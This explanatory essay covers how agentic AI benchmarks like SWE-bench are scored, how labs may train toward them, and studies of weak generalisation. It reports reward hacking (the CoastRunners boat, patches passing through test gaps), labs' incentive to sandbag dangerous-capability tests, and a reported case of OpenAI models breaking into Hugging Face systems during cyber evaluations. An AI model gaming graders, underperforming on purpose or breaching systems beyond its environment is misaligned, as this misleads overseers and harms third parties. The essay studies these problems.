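# Benchmark competition among AI labs and the overstatement of capability gains

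## What an agentic benchmark is and how its score is made

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a stated rule for scoring the answers. Developers compare systems by running them on the same tasks and ranking them by score. Older benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with one right answer, such as which of four options is correct or which object a photograph shows. Many newer ones are agentic benchmarks, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) is given a job, such as repairing a piece of software or finding a security flaw. The model also receives tools for the job and works on its own through many steps. A model working this way is called an agent.

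AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders tend to read a higher score as a sign of a more capable model. A lab can raise its scores by building a better model, but also by developing a model to do well on the tests in particular, which critics call benchmaxxing. Outsiders cannot tell from the published score alone how much of a gain comes from each.

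### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the standard test of software repair. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Users report faults there in written notes called issues. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. They then ran those tests on the code without the fix and again with it, and kept only the candidates with at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

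One of these tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for other software. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain option was on. The model gets the text of that report and a copy of the Sphinx code from that time, but it cannot see the developers' fix or the tests. Finding the code to change can take a long search. Across the whole set, an issue averages 195 words and a codebase 438,000 lines, of which the developers' fix changes about 33.

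A model by itself only produces text, so software called a harness turns that text into action. The harness also gives the model instructions, tools, memory and limits. In a typical harness for software tasks, the model writes a command, such as a search for a word or a request to open a file. The harness runs it on an isolated copy of the code and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits a patch (a file that lists the lines to add and remove) or exhausts its budget. The budget may limit steps, time, money or tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It also covers reasoning effort, a setting for how much text a model may produce before it answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), who ran nine models on nine benchmarks with shared software, report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a single attempt at an agentic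 task often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The 2023 experiments used a much simpler harness, with no tools and no loop. The researchers picked some files, sent them to the model with the issue, and took the patch it returned. For the Sphinx task they used SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work, and made the search easy by sending the complete files that the developers' fix had changed, 1,558 lines of input in all. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch treated the option as always on, whereas the developers' patch checked the setting first.

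A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the agent did the task. SWE-bench's grader is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, tests that failed before the developers' fix, checks whether the reported fault is gone. The second, a median of 51 tests per task, checks that the rest of the software still works. In the Sphinx task, one test generates documentation with the option off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch was nearly correct but failed that test, and because SWE-bench gives no partial credit, the whole task counted as unresolved.

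The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, resolved 1.96 per cent, or about 45 tasks, when a keyword search chose the files to send. The same model resolved 110 when the researchers sent the files that the developers had edited. Raising the limit on the keyword search results from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens lowered its score to 1.22 per cent, apparently because it could not find the relevant lines among so much other code. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget, and "model X scores 40 per cent" leaves out two of the three. Kapoor and colleagues, who use the word scaffold for the prompts, tools and control logic around a model, looked at earlier evaluations on their nine benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models on their list with the same scaffold, so few of the published comparisons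 were like for like.

Some of the original tasks were unsolvable or had misleading tests, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) recounts, so OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted. Other agentic benchmarks follow the same pattern but use a different grader. Some compare the agent's final answer with a stored one, some inspect the state of a database, and some use a second language model as the judge. In many security tests, the target system holds a secret string that only a successful intruder can read, and the grader checks whether the agent has produced it.

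*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions that must hold for a benchmark score to reflect the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task when, and only when, it has that ability. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success when, and only when, the agent has completed the task. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven. Such flaws can understate agents' ability, as when a task is impossible, or overstate it, as when a test is too loose.

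### The same task as training material

Automatic grading makes it practical to score thousands of attempts at a task, which reinforcement learning (RL) requires. In RL, the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely and the steps in low-scoring attempts less likely. The cycle repeats on the same task or another one.

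Suppose a model tries the Sphinx repair eight times and passes twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. In one common form of RL, the training software weights each attempt by its score minus that average, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every word and command in an attempt gets that attempt's weight. If one passing patch repaired the fault and the other passed only because of a gap in the tests, both get +0.75, and the model becomes more likely to do either again.

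An RL environment packages a task, a simulated workplace and a grader. A SWE-bench task has all three parts: an issue to fix, a working copy of the code, and tests that determine whether a patch passes or fails. Whether the task is a test or training material depends only on whether the lab reports the grade as a result or uses it to update the model.

Jimenez and colleagues used one collection method to build both the benchmark and a training set. The training set contains 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes, taken from 37 other projects to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. They used it for supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the correct fix and learns to reproduce it, so they could drop the rule that every pair must come with tests. An RL environment would need that rule because the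 tests produce the grade. The filtering steps that produced the benchmark would then work just as well for producing a similar training set.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

RL strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including behaviour the task's designers did not intend. Earning the score in such an unintended way is called reward hacking. A classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that points would reflect good racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in circles, timing each turn to hit them again.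 Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The training had worked as designed. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI lab, attributed the result to the points for the targets, which are an example of a shaping reward. Shaping rewards give credit on the way to a distant goal to make the goal easier to learn. They can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each bonus equals the change in some fixed measure of position, such as distance covered towards the finish line. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall, because the points it loses on the way back cancel those it gained. CoastRunners gave points for the same targets on every lap, so circling was the best way to score points.

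This definition depends on what the designers intended, not on the player's state of mind. NIST, the US government's standards institute, took the same position on evaluations in late 2025. An unintended solution spoils a measurement whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have understood what the evaluators expected. It also distorts comparisons, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can score below one that uses the loophole. NIST regards a model's tendency to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate question.

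The problem is older than RL. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was exam results, which distinguish less and less well between students as everyone comes to expect good ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI, applies the point to benchmarks and lists three ways a score can drift from the ability it is meant to measure: training on public data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards the preferences of the people who rate the answers.

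We can't tell from Strathern's sentence how much a particular score overstates capability, or whether anyone can correct for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a useful distinction here between selecting by a measure and intervening to move it.

Selection alone is enough to inflate a score. Suppose a lab trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus random noise. The winning version probably has high ability and probably also got lucky, so its score overstates its ability even though nobody has tampered with anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, since height is imperfectly correlated with skill. To see the size of the effect, suppose that true ability across the versions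 averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 4, that luck adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, and that both are normally distributed. Ability then accounts for 16/(16 + 9), or 64 per cent, of the variance in scores. A version that scores 60 has an expected ability of 50 + 0.64 × 10 = 56.4, which is above average but below its score. Anyone who knows the average and the two standard deviations can make this correction, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat.

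Intervention is harder to undo. Manheim and Garrabrant give two classroom examples. In the first, a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, which can raise their marks on two different tests. A pupil's mark on one test will then probably predict the mark on the other less well, because the drill has altered a skill that used to affect both. In the second, a teacher simply changes the marks, which moves the measure without improving anyone's learning. A lab that trains a model on tasks resembling a benchmark looks more like the first teacher, and the model may well learn something generally useful. The boat in the lagoon fits another case in the paper, the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In such cases, someone attaches a reward to a measure, and whoever seeks the reward changes the measure in a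 way its designer had not considered.

A correction worked out beforehand fails in these cases because training has changed the relationship between score and ability that the correction relied on. Rerunning the benchmark does not help either, since repetition tends to average out luck, but a habit learned in training appears in every run. A held-out test, whose tasks the developer did not have during training, is more likely to expose the habit, and the less its tasks resemble those the model practised on, the more likely it is to do so.

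## What a lab gains and risks by chasing a higher score

A lab may train its model for a benchmark even when it expects the score to overstate how well the model will do elsewhere. It may do this because customers, investors, journalists and job applicants see the score on the day of release but need much longer to judge the model for themselves.

### Who acts on a score

Investors give scores some weight. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), analysts at PitchBook, which researches companies for investors, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", or protection against competitors. They first cited the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work in the same family as SWE-bench. It had scored 69.2 per cent, against 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They then wrote that the moat was really Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which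 they credited with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54 per cent of enterprise coding.

A lead on that benchmark did not guarantee satisfied users. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) linked its slower third-quarter growth to a weak period in "relative practical model quality" and named Opus 4.8 among the models people had disliked. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still rose 47 per cent in the quarter.

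Buyers say they care most about results at work. In the first half of 2026, the consultancy Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Its *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55 per cent measured success by productivity and 51 per cent by lower costs. These measures apply to a product the buyer already has, so they don't show how a company picks the two or three models it will try. A published score could matter a good deal more at that stage.

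The effect of a benchmark lead on recruiting is harder to establish. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors it might fail to keep key staff. Researchers may well prefer to work where the strongest models are, so a lead plausibly attracts recruits, but this is a guess rather than a measured effect.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter. NDTV Profit's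 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned slower growth could strain its cash, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*.

Anthropic's shareholders have less power over the company than these figures might suggest. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep under pressure from shareholders, but customers can still move to a rival whose model looks better.

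### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's article on Epoch's 2026 count, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

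The figure of 17 appears to count models, so a lab that replaces its own leading model adds to the total. Globaia, a small organisation that uses the same index, counted 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. Some of these changes are less certain than a ranking makes them look. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took the record sixteen days later. In Epoch AI's table, o3 scores 147.06 and Gemini 144.63, but their 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap (145.34 to 148.51 for o3 and 142.62 to 147.29 for Gemini).

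Because the index combines many tests, training a model for one of them should raise the index less than it raises that test's score. But labs also advertise their scores on individual tests, where a few weeks of targeted training could decide who ranks first on release day. A quick gain is worth more than a slow one to a lab that expects to lose first place within two months.

### Two reported cases

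In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that month that the break-in came as OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods and racing Anthropic to develop the most sophisticated cyber security capabilities. Ars Technica also ran the report, as *AI arms race in line for a reckoning after OpenAI hacking incident* (2026). According to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, some of these people also said that earlier testing had shown models could escape their environments and attempt real-world damage, and that OpenAI had been warned its approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

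The report's claim about motive depends on these people, none of whom gave their names. OpenAI's public comments at the time were general. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The next day OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers and said that "speculative details" were circulating (ITPro, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). Neither comment confirms or denies the newspaper's account.

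OpenAI's investigation later supported part of this account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company had seen the signs weeks before the breach. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cyber security evaluations, including ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. However, warning signs in a model's behaviour do not show whether colleagues warned about a training method, or whether competition with Anthropic was the reason for that method.

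In the other case, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used contractors to raise the position of its Grok 3 model on WebDev Arena, a coding leaderboard. AI CERTs, a certification company that summarised the story, said the work ran through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the leaderboard's tasks.

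Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a visitor to WebDev Arena asked for a website, two anonymous models each built one, and the visitor voted for the better one. The leaderboard turned those votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which assigns each model a strength so that the chance of model A beating model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A model with strength 3 should win 60 per cent of its votes against a model with strength 2. To climb, a model had to win more often on the kinds of request that visitors made. Contractors who wrote similar requests and judged the answers would have given xAI practice material for those kinds of request.

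Critics called this "hillclimbing" and warned that it could fit a model too closely to a public test. The chief executive of LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. He has a point, since a lab whose model builds poor websites ought to collect examples of good ones. But Business Insider reported that the projects were meant to improve Grok's rank, and a lab with that aim would stop collecting data on anything leaderboard visitors rarely asked for.

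### Paying for one task among several

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer and a worker whose job has several parts. The worker decides how to divide effort among the parts, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results.

In the simplest version the job has two parts and the employer can measure only the first. She pays a fixed wage plus a bonus $b$ for each unit of measured output. A higher bonus draws more effort into the first part, and if the two parts compete for the worker's time, some of that effort comes out of the second. The best bonus is

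$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,s}{1 + r\sigma^2 k}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured parts, and $s$ is how much unmeasured effort is lost for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, which accounts for risk, $r$ is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure, and $k$ is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of measured effort.

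Suppose the measure has no noise, so the denominator is 1, and both parts are worth 1 to the employer. If each extra unit of measured effort reduces the other kind by half a unit, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it reduces the other kind by a full unit, the best bonus is zero. This helps explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist, a puzzle that Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to solve. $s$ can also be negative, when work on the measured part makes the other part easier. The bonus should then be larger than $B_1$.

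A lab is like the worker, with its benchmark score as the measured part of the job and usefulness in ordinary work as the part that outsiders observe slowly and unevenly. The main dispute about benchmark training is then about $s$. If practice on benchmark-like tasks builds general skill, rewarding scores does little harm and may do good. If it uses up computing power and staff time that would have improved the model elsewhere, rewarding scores makes models worse than they could have been. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can lower the bonus when she sees the side effects, whereas no single person sets the reward that the market gives a lab for a high score.

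### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab can use a unit of computing power for broad training, which adds 1 point to its benchmark score and 1 point to the model's usefulness, or for narrow training, which adds 1.5 points to the score and 0.2 to usefulness. Customers and investors reward the lab for both, with weight $w$ on the score and $1 - w$ on usefulness.

Broad training yields $w + (1 - w) = 1$ for any weight $w$. Narrow training yields $1.5w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 1.3w$, which exceeds 1 when $w$ is above 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. At a weight of 0.5, narrow training yields 0.85, so the lab does better with broad training. At 0.7, narrow training yields 1.11 and is the better choice.

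Suppose one lab spends ten units on broad training and a rival spends ten on narrow training. The first lab's model gains 10 points in score and 10 in usefulness, while the rival's gains 15 in score and 2 in usefulness. A buyer who expects each point of score to bring a point of usefulness, as it did for the first lab, would overestimate the rival's gain in usefulness by 13 points. The first lab also loses first place, even though its model is more useful.

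The weight on the score probably falls over time, since people know the score at launch and learn about usefulness later. Suppose the weight is 0.8 in the weeks after a release and 0.3 afterwards. A lab that earns half its reward in each period faces an average weight of 0.55, and broad training is the better strategy. If it earns three-quarters of its reward in the launch period, the average is 0.675 and narrow training is better. Short leads make the second case more likely, because a model has less time to win customers through its usefulness before a newer one replaces it.

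In practice, each additional unit of narrow training probably adds less than the one before, so a lab would mix the two kinds. The example also assumes that nobody punishes a lab for narrow training.

### Reasons to hold back

If a lab expects to lose an amount $c$ for each unit of narrow training because outsiders may find out, the threshold for $w$ rises to $(0.8 + c)/1.3$. A one-in-four chance of losing 1 point makes $c$ equal to 0.25 and raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.81. Once $c$ reaches 0.5, narrow training is never worthwhile, even if market rewards depend only on the score. The real penalty depends on whether outsiders regard narrow training as cheating. In xAI's case, the head of the company that ran the leaderboard publicly defended the practice, which suggests that $c$ can be small.

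Labs can have a reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model becomes good enough at, say, attacking computer systems. These safeguards can delay a release or limit who may use the model. A lab could get a lower score by giving the model a small budget or a poor harness. Deliberate underperformance on a test is often called sandbagging.

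A high score on a cyber security test appeals to customers who want to find flaws in their own systems, but it also shows that the model could help an attacker, which gives labs a reason to understate what the model can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was racing for the lead in this field. If a lab did understate its model's abilities, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it should restrict.

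Legal risk can also give labs a reason to be modest about their models' dangerous skills. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. When a case depends on what a developer knew, plaintiffs could use its published scores on dangerous tasks as evidence.

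A company selling shares has the opposite worry, that it will disclose too little. Anthropic spent 93 of its filing's 335 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, which went public in June, spent 38 of more than 250 pages on risks. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger to sound like a normal company. The page count doesn't show whether it did, because companies commonly list a wide range of risks before an IPO, as Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

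A lab that overstates its capabilities to investors can be liable for large damages under US securities law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling them, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They generally don't have to prove intent to deceive. They can recover at most the offering price, which puts the theoretical ceiling for Anthropic's IPO at $81.3 billion, though buyers have a loss to claim only if the shares fall below $83. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a launch post or an interview, investors usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must show intent or recklessness. These rules apply after the fact, and the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), carries a notice that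 the SEC has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

A lab's advertising to customers is subject to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a consumer protection law that bans deceptive practices. The commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A lab that accurately reports a score, along with the harness and the budget, has probably said nothing false, even if it trained hard for that test. But if training for the test inflated the score, the score alone might not be a reasonable basis for a broader claim such as "Our model is the best at software work."

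## Training on tasks built like the benchmark

A lab that wants a good benchmark score at launch can train its model on tasks that resemble the test. Training on the benchmark's own tasks would contaminate the result, but the lab can write or buy thousands of others in the same format and turn them into RL environments for training. This raises the benchmark score, but the model improves at other work only to the extent that the training transfers.

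### Sutskever's account

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence, described this process in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. They were discussing why models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then apologises and brings back the first when the user points out the second.

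Sutskever suggested that the cause might lie in how labs choose their training material. In pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, labs use nearly all the text they can get, so they have little to choose. For RL, they have to decide which environments to build. He had heard that every company has a team that keeps producing new ones, and he suggested that these teams "inadvertently" take ideas from the evaluations because they want the results to look great at release.

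His explanation also depends on models generalising badly, meaning that they fail to apply what they have learned to new situations. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, where people solve short coding puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought that models were like a more extreme version of the first student, because labs collect every puzzle they can find and then generate variations.

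Patel liked this explanation and remarked that the "real reward hacking" came from researchers paying too much attention to evaluations, a line often misattributed to Sutskever. Patel then described two possible solutions. Labs could train on a wider range of environments, so that a model practises more of what people need, or they could look for a training method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in others.

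### The trade in RL environments

Labs have spent a lot of money on the first option. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at specialist startups, large labs and newer companies that train their own models. One typical product closely resembles a task in SWE-bench Verified, and another is a working imitation of an app, such as a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A coding environment usually holds one task, while an imitation app can support hundreds.

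Startups sell these environments, as do companies such as Surge AI, Mercor and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with a few complex software tasks costing $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Under a shared licence, a vendor can sell the same tasks to several competing labs, and training on them could raise all of the labs' scores at once.

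The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model would soon produce 500,000 tokens per attempt, that a lab would run 64 attempts per task, and that a million tokens cost $15. Training on a task once would then cost 0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480, and using it five times would cost $2,400. They argued that paying only $100 for the task would therefore waste expensive compute on poor material. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and gains if labs accept this argument. The token count was a forecast, extrapolated from about 100,000 per attempt at the time.

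Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their main quality problem. A model might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the project that the vendor forgot to remove. A vendor may need many rounds of repairs before a grader is reliable. RL also can't learn from a task when every attempt fails, because each attempt scores the average. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that is never solved may be impossible. One lab researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy imitation websites. Vendors also struggle to check the work of their contractors, some of whom may use a language model to do it.

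The trade has grown fast. In February 2026 Scale AI, whose Outlier platform featured in the xAI case, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the startup's investors included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, American vendors also sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including RL environments. The same article attributes all of the improvement between models that share a base, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes RL. If that is right, the choice of environments largely determines where a new model improves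 on the last one.

Many environments imitate jobs rather than benchmarks. Barber and Denain found growing demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports, and for coding environments that include the project tracker and code editor programmers use. Their interviews do not show how often labs buy environments with a particular benchmark in mind.

### Test platforms that double as training platforms

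Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor also serve as RL training platforms. Harbor is the official software for running Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands. They argue that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for training. Keeping the test tasks secret gives limited protection, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. They propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, messy real-world tasks. They asked an agent to publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store and studied the record of its work in detail.

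Training and benchmarking also overlap in who builds the environments and what buyers use them for. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people who create widely used benchmarks are probably the best at building training tasks. A startup employee estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

Some developers state that they train on tasks in a benchmark's format. *Orchard* (2026), which describes an open-source training system, says that the system's software-engineering version targets SWE-bench-style tasks, and it reports results mainly on SWE-bench Verified. This is normal research practice, and readers can allow for it because the paper discloses it.

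As benchmarks age, they also become less able to distinguish between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a statistical study, found that a benchmark's age and its number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of this decline. Private test sets made no systematic difference once the analysis controlled for age. The study attributes the effect of age to repeated exposure to a fixed format, which encourages developers to optimise for it. However, scores on an old benchmark would also bunch together near the top if models had become better at everything, so the correlation with age doesn't show which explanation is right.

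### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested the usual safeguard directly. Developers commonly divide a benchmark's questions into a training set and a test set, train on the first and report the score on the second. The researchers trained one model in this way and another, which they called the oracle, on the test questions themselves. They then compared the two models on the test set. They defined the Oracle Performance Gap as

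$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where $P_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle's accuracy and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the model that practised on the training set. If the oracle scores 80 per cent and the other model 60, the gap is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

The experiments used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and four sets of questions, three in mathematics and one in healthcare. With RL, the gap between training on the test questions and training on the training questions almost disappeared. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the larger model scored 68.80 per cent before training, 74.04 after RL on the training questions and 74.00 after RL on the test questions. On the healthcare questions it scored 52.24, 75.20 and 75.60. Across all eight combinations of model and benchmark,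 the gap was between −0.77 and 1.07 per cent. Training the larger model on only a tenth of the MATH training questions raised its score to 73.64.

Chen and colleagues treat the oracle's score as the ceiling. If ordinary training already reaches it, a method that produced better general reasoning would only tie with a worse one. The test questions are so similar to the training questions that seeing them in advance gives no advantage. A good score is then evidence that the model can answer that kind of question, but weak evidence about anything else.

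The ceiling may apply only to this training recipe, and a better recipe could still rise above it. In RL, the model is graded only on whether its answer is right, so the oracle was never given a correct solution to copy. Five light passes over the test questions may have been too few for it to memorise them.

With supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the gap was between 5 and 36 per cent, which the researchers regard as the normal pattern. But supervised fine-tuning is a poor baseline for RL, because seven of the eight supervised oracles scored no higher than the same model before any fine-tuning. On MATH, for example, the larger model's score fell from 68.80 to 64.20 after training on the test questions.

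Their next experiment tested how far the gains from practice carry over to less similar problems. They pooled 44,785 problems and used software that places similar texts close together to pick 2,000 from one small region. They trained the models on those and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each further from the region than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, then 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25, and lost 2.50 points on the furthest. The smaller model followed the same pattern, from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. On 80 problems, 2.5 points is only two answers, so the steady decline is better supported than the loss on the furthest set.

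In another experiment, they rewrote MATH problems so that each contained a false rule, such as a changed order of operations, and told the models to apply it. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.80 to 41.20 per cent, and it often went back to the standard rule. The researchers compared the same trained models on two tests, so the drop does not show that RL caused the weakness.

Chen and colleagues (2026) published the revised paper in July 2026. They found similar gaps with another model family, another RL method and other kinds of questions. They did not test frontier models, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for writing code.

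### Gains that did not carry over to new Terminal-Bench tasks

A small study of agents, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), found something similar. It compared three optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness and keep the changes that raise its pass rate. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed the same, so this was harness tuning rather than RL, but each optimiser worked from a fixed set of benchmark tasks, much as a lab's training does.

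Each optimiser got 200 attempts at 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 and on 10 new hard tasks, running every task twice. They report the results as percentages for the first 12 tasks and for all 22 together. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of successful runs on the new tasks alone:

| Agent | 12 practised tasks (24 runs) | 10 new tasks (20 runs) |
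|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

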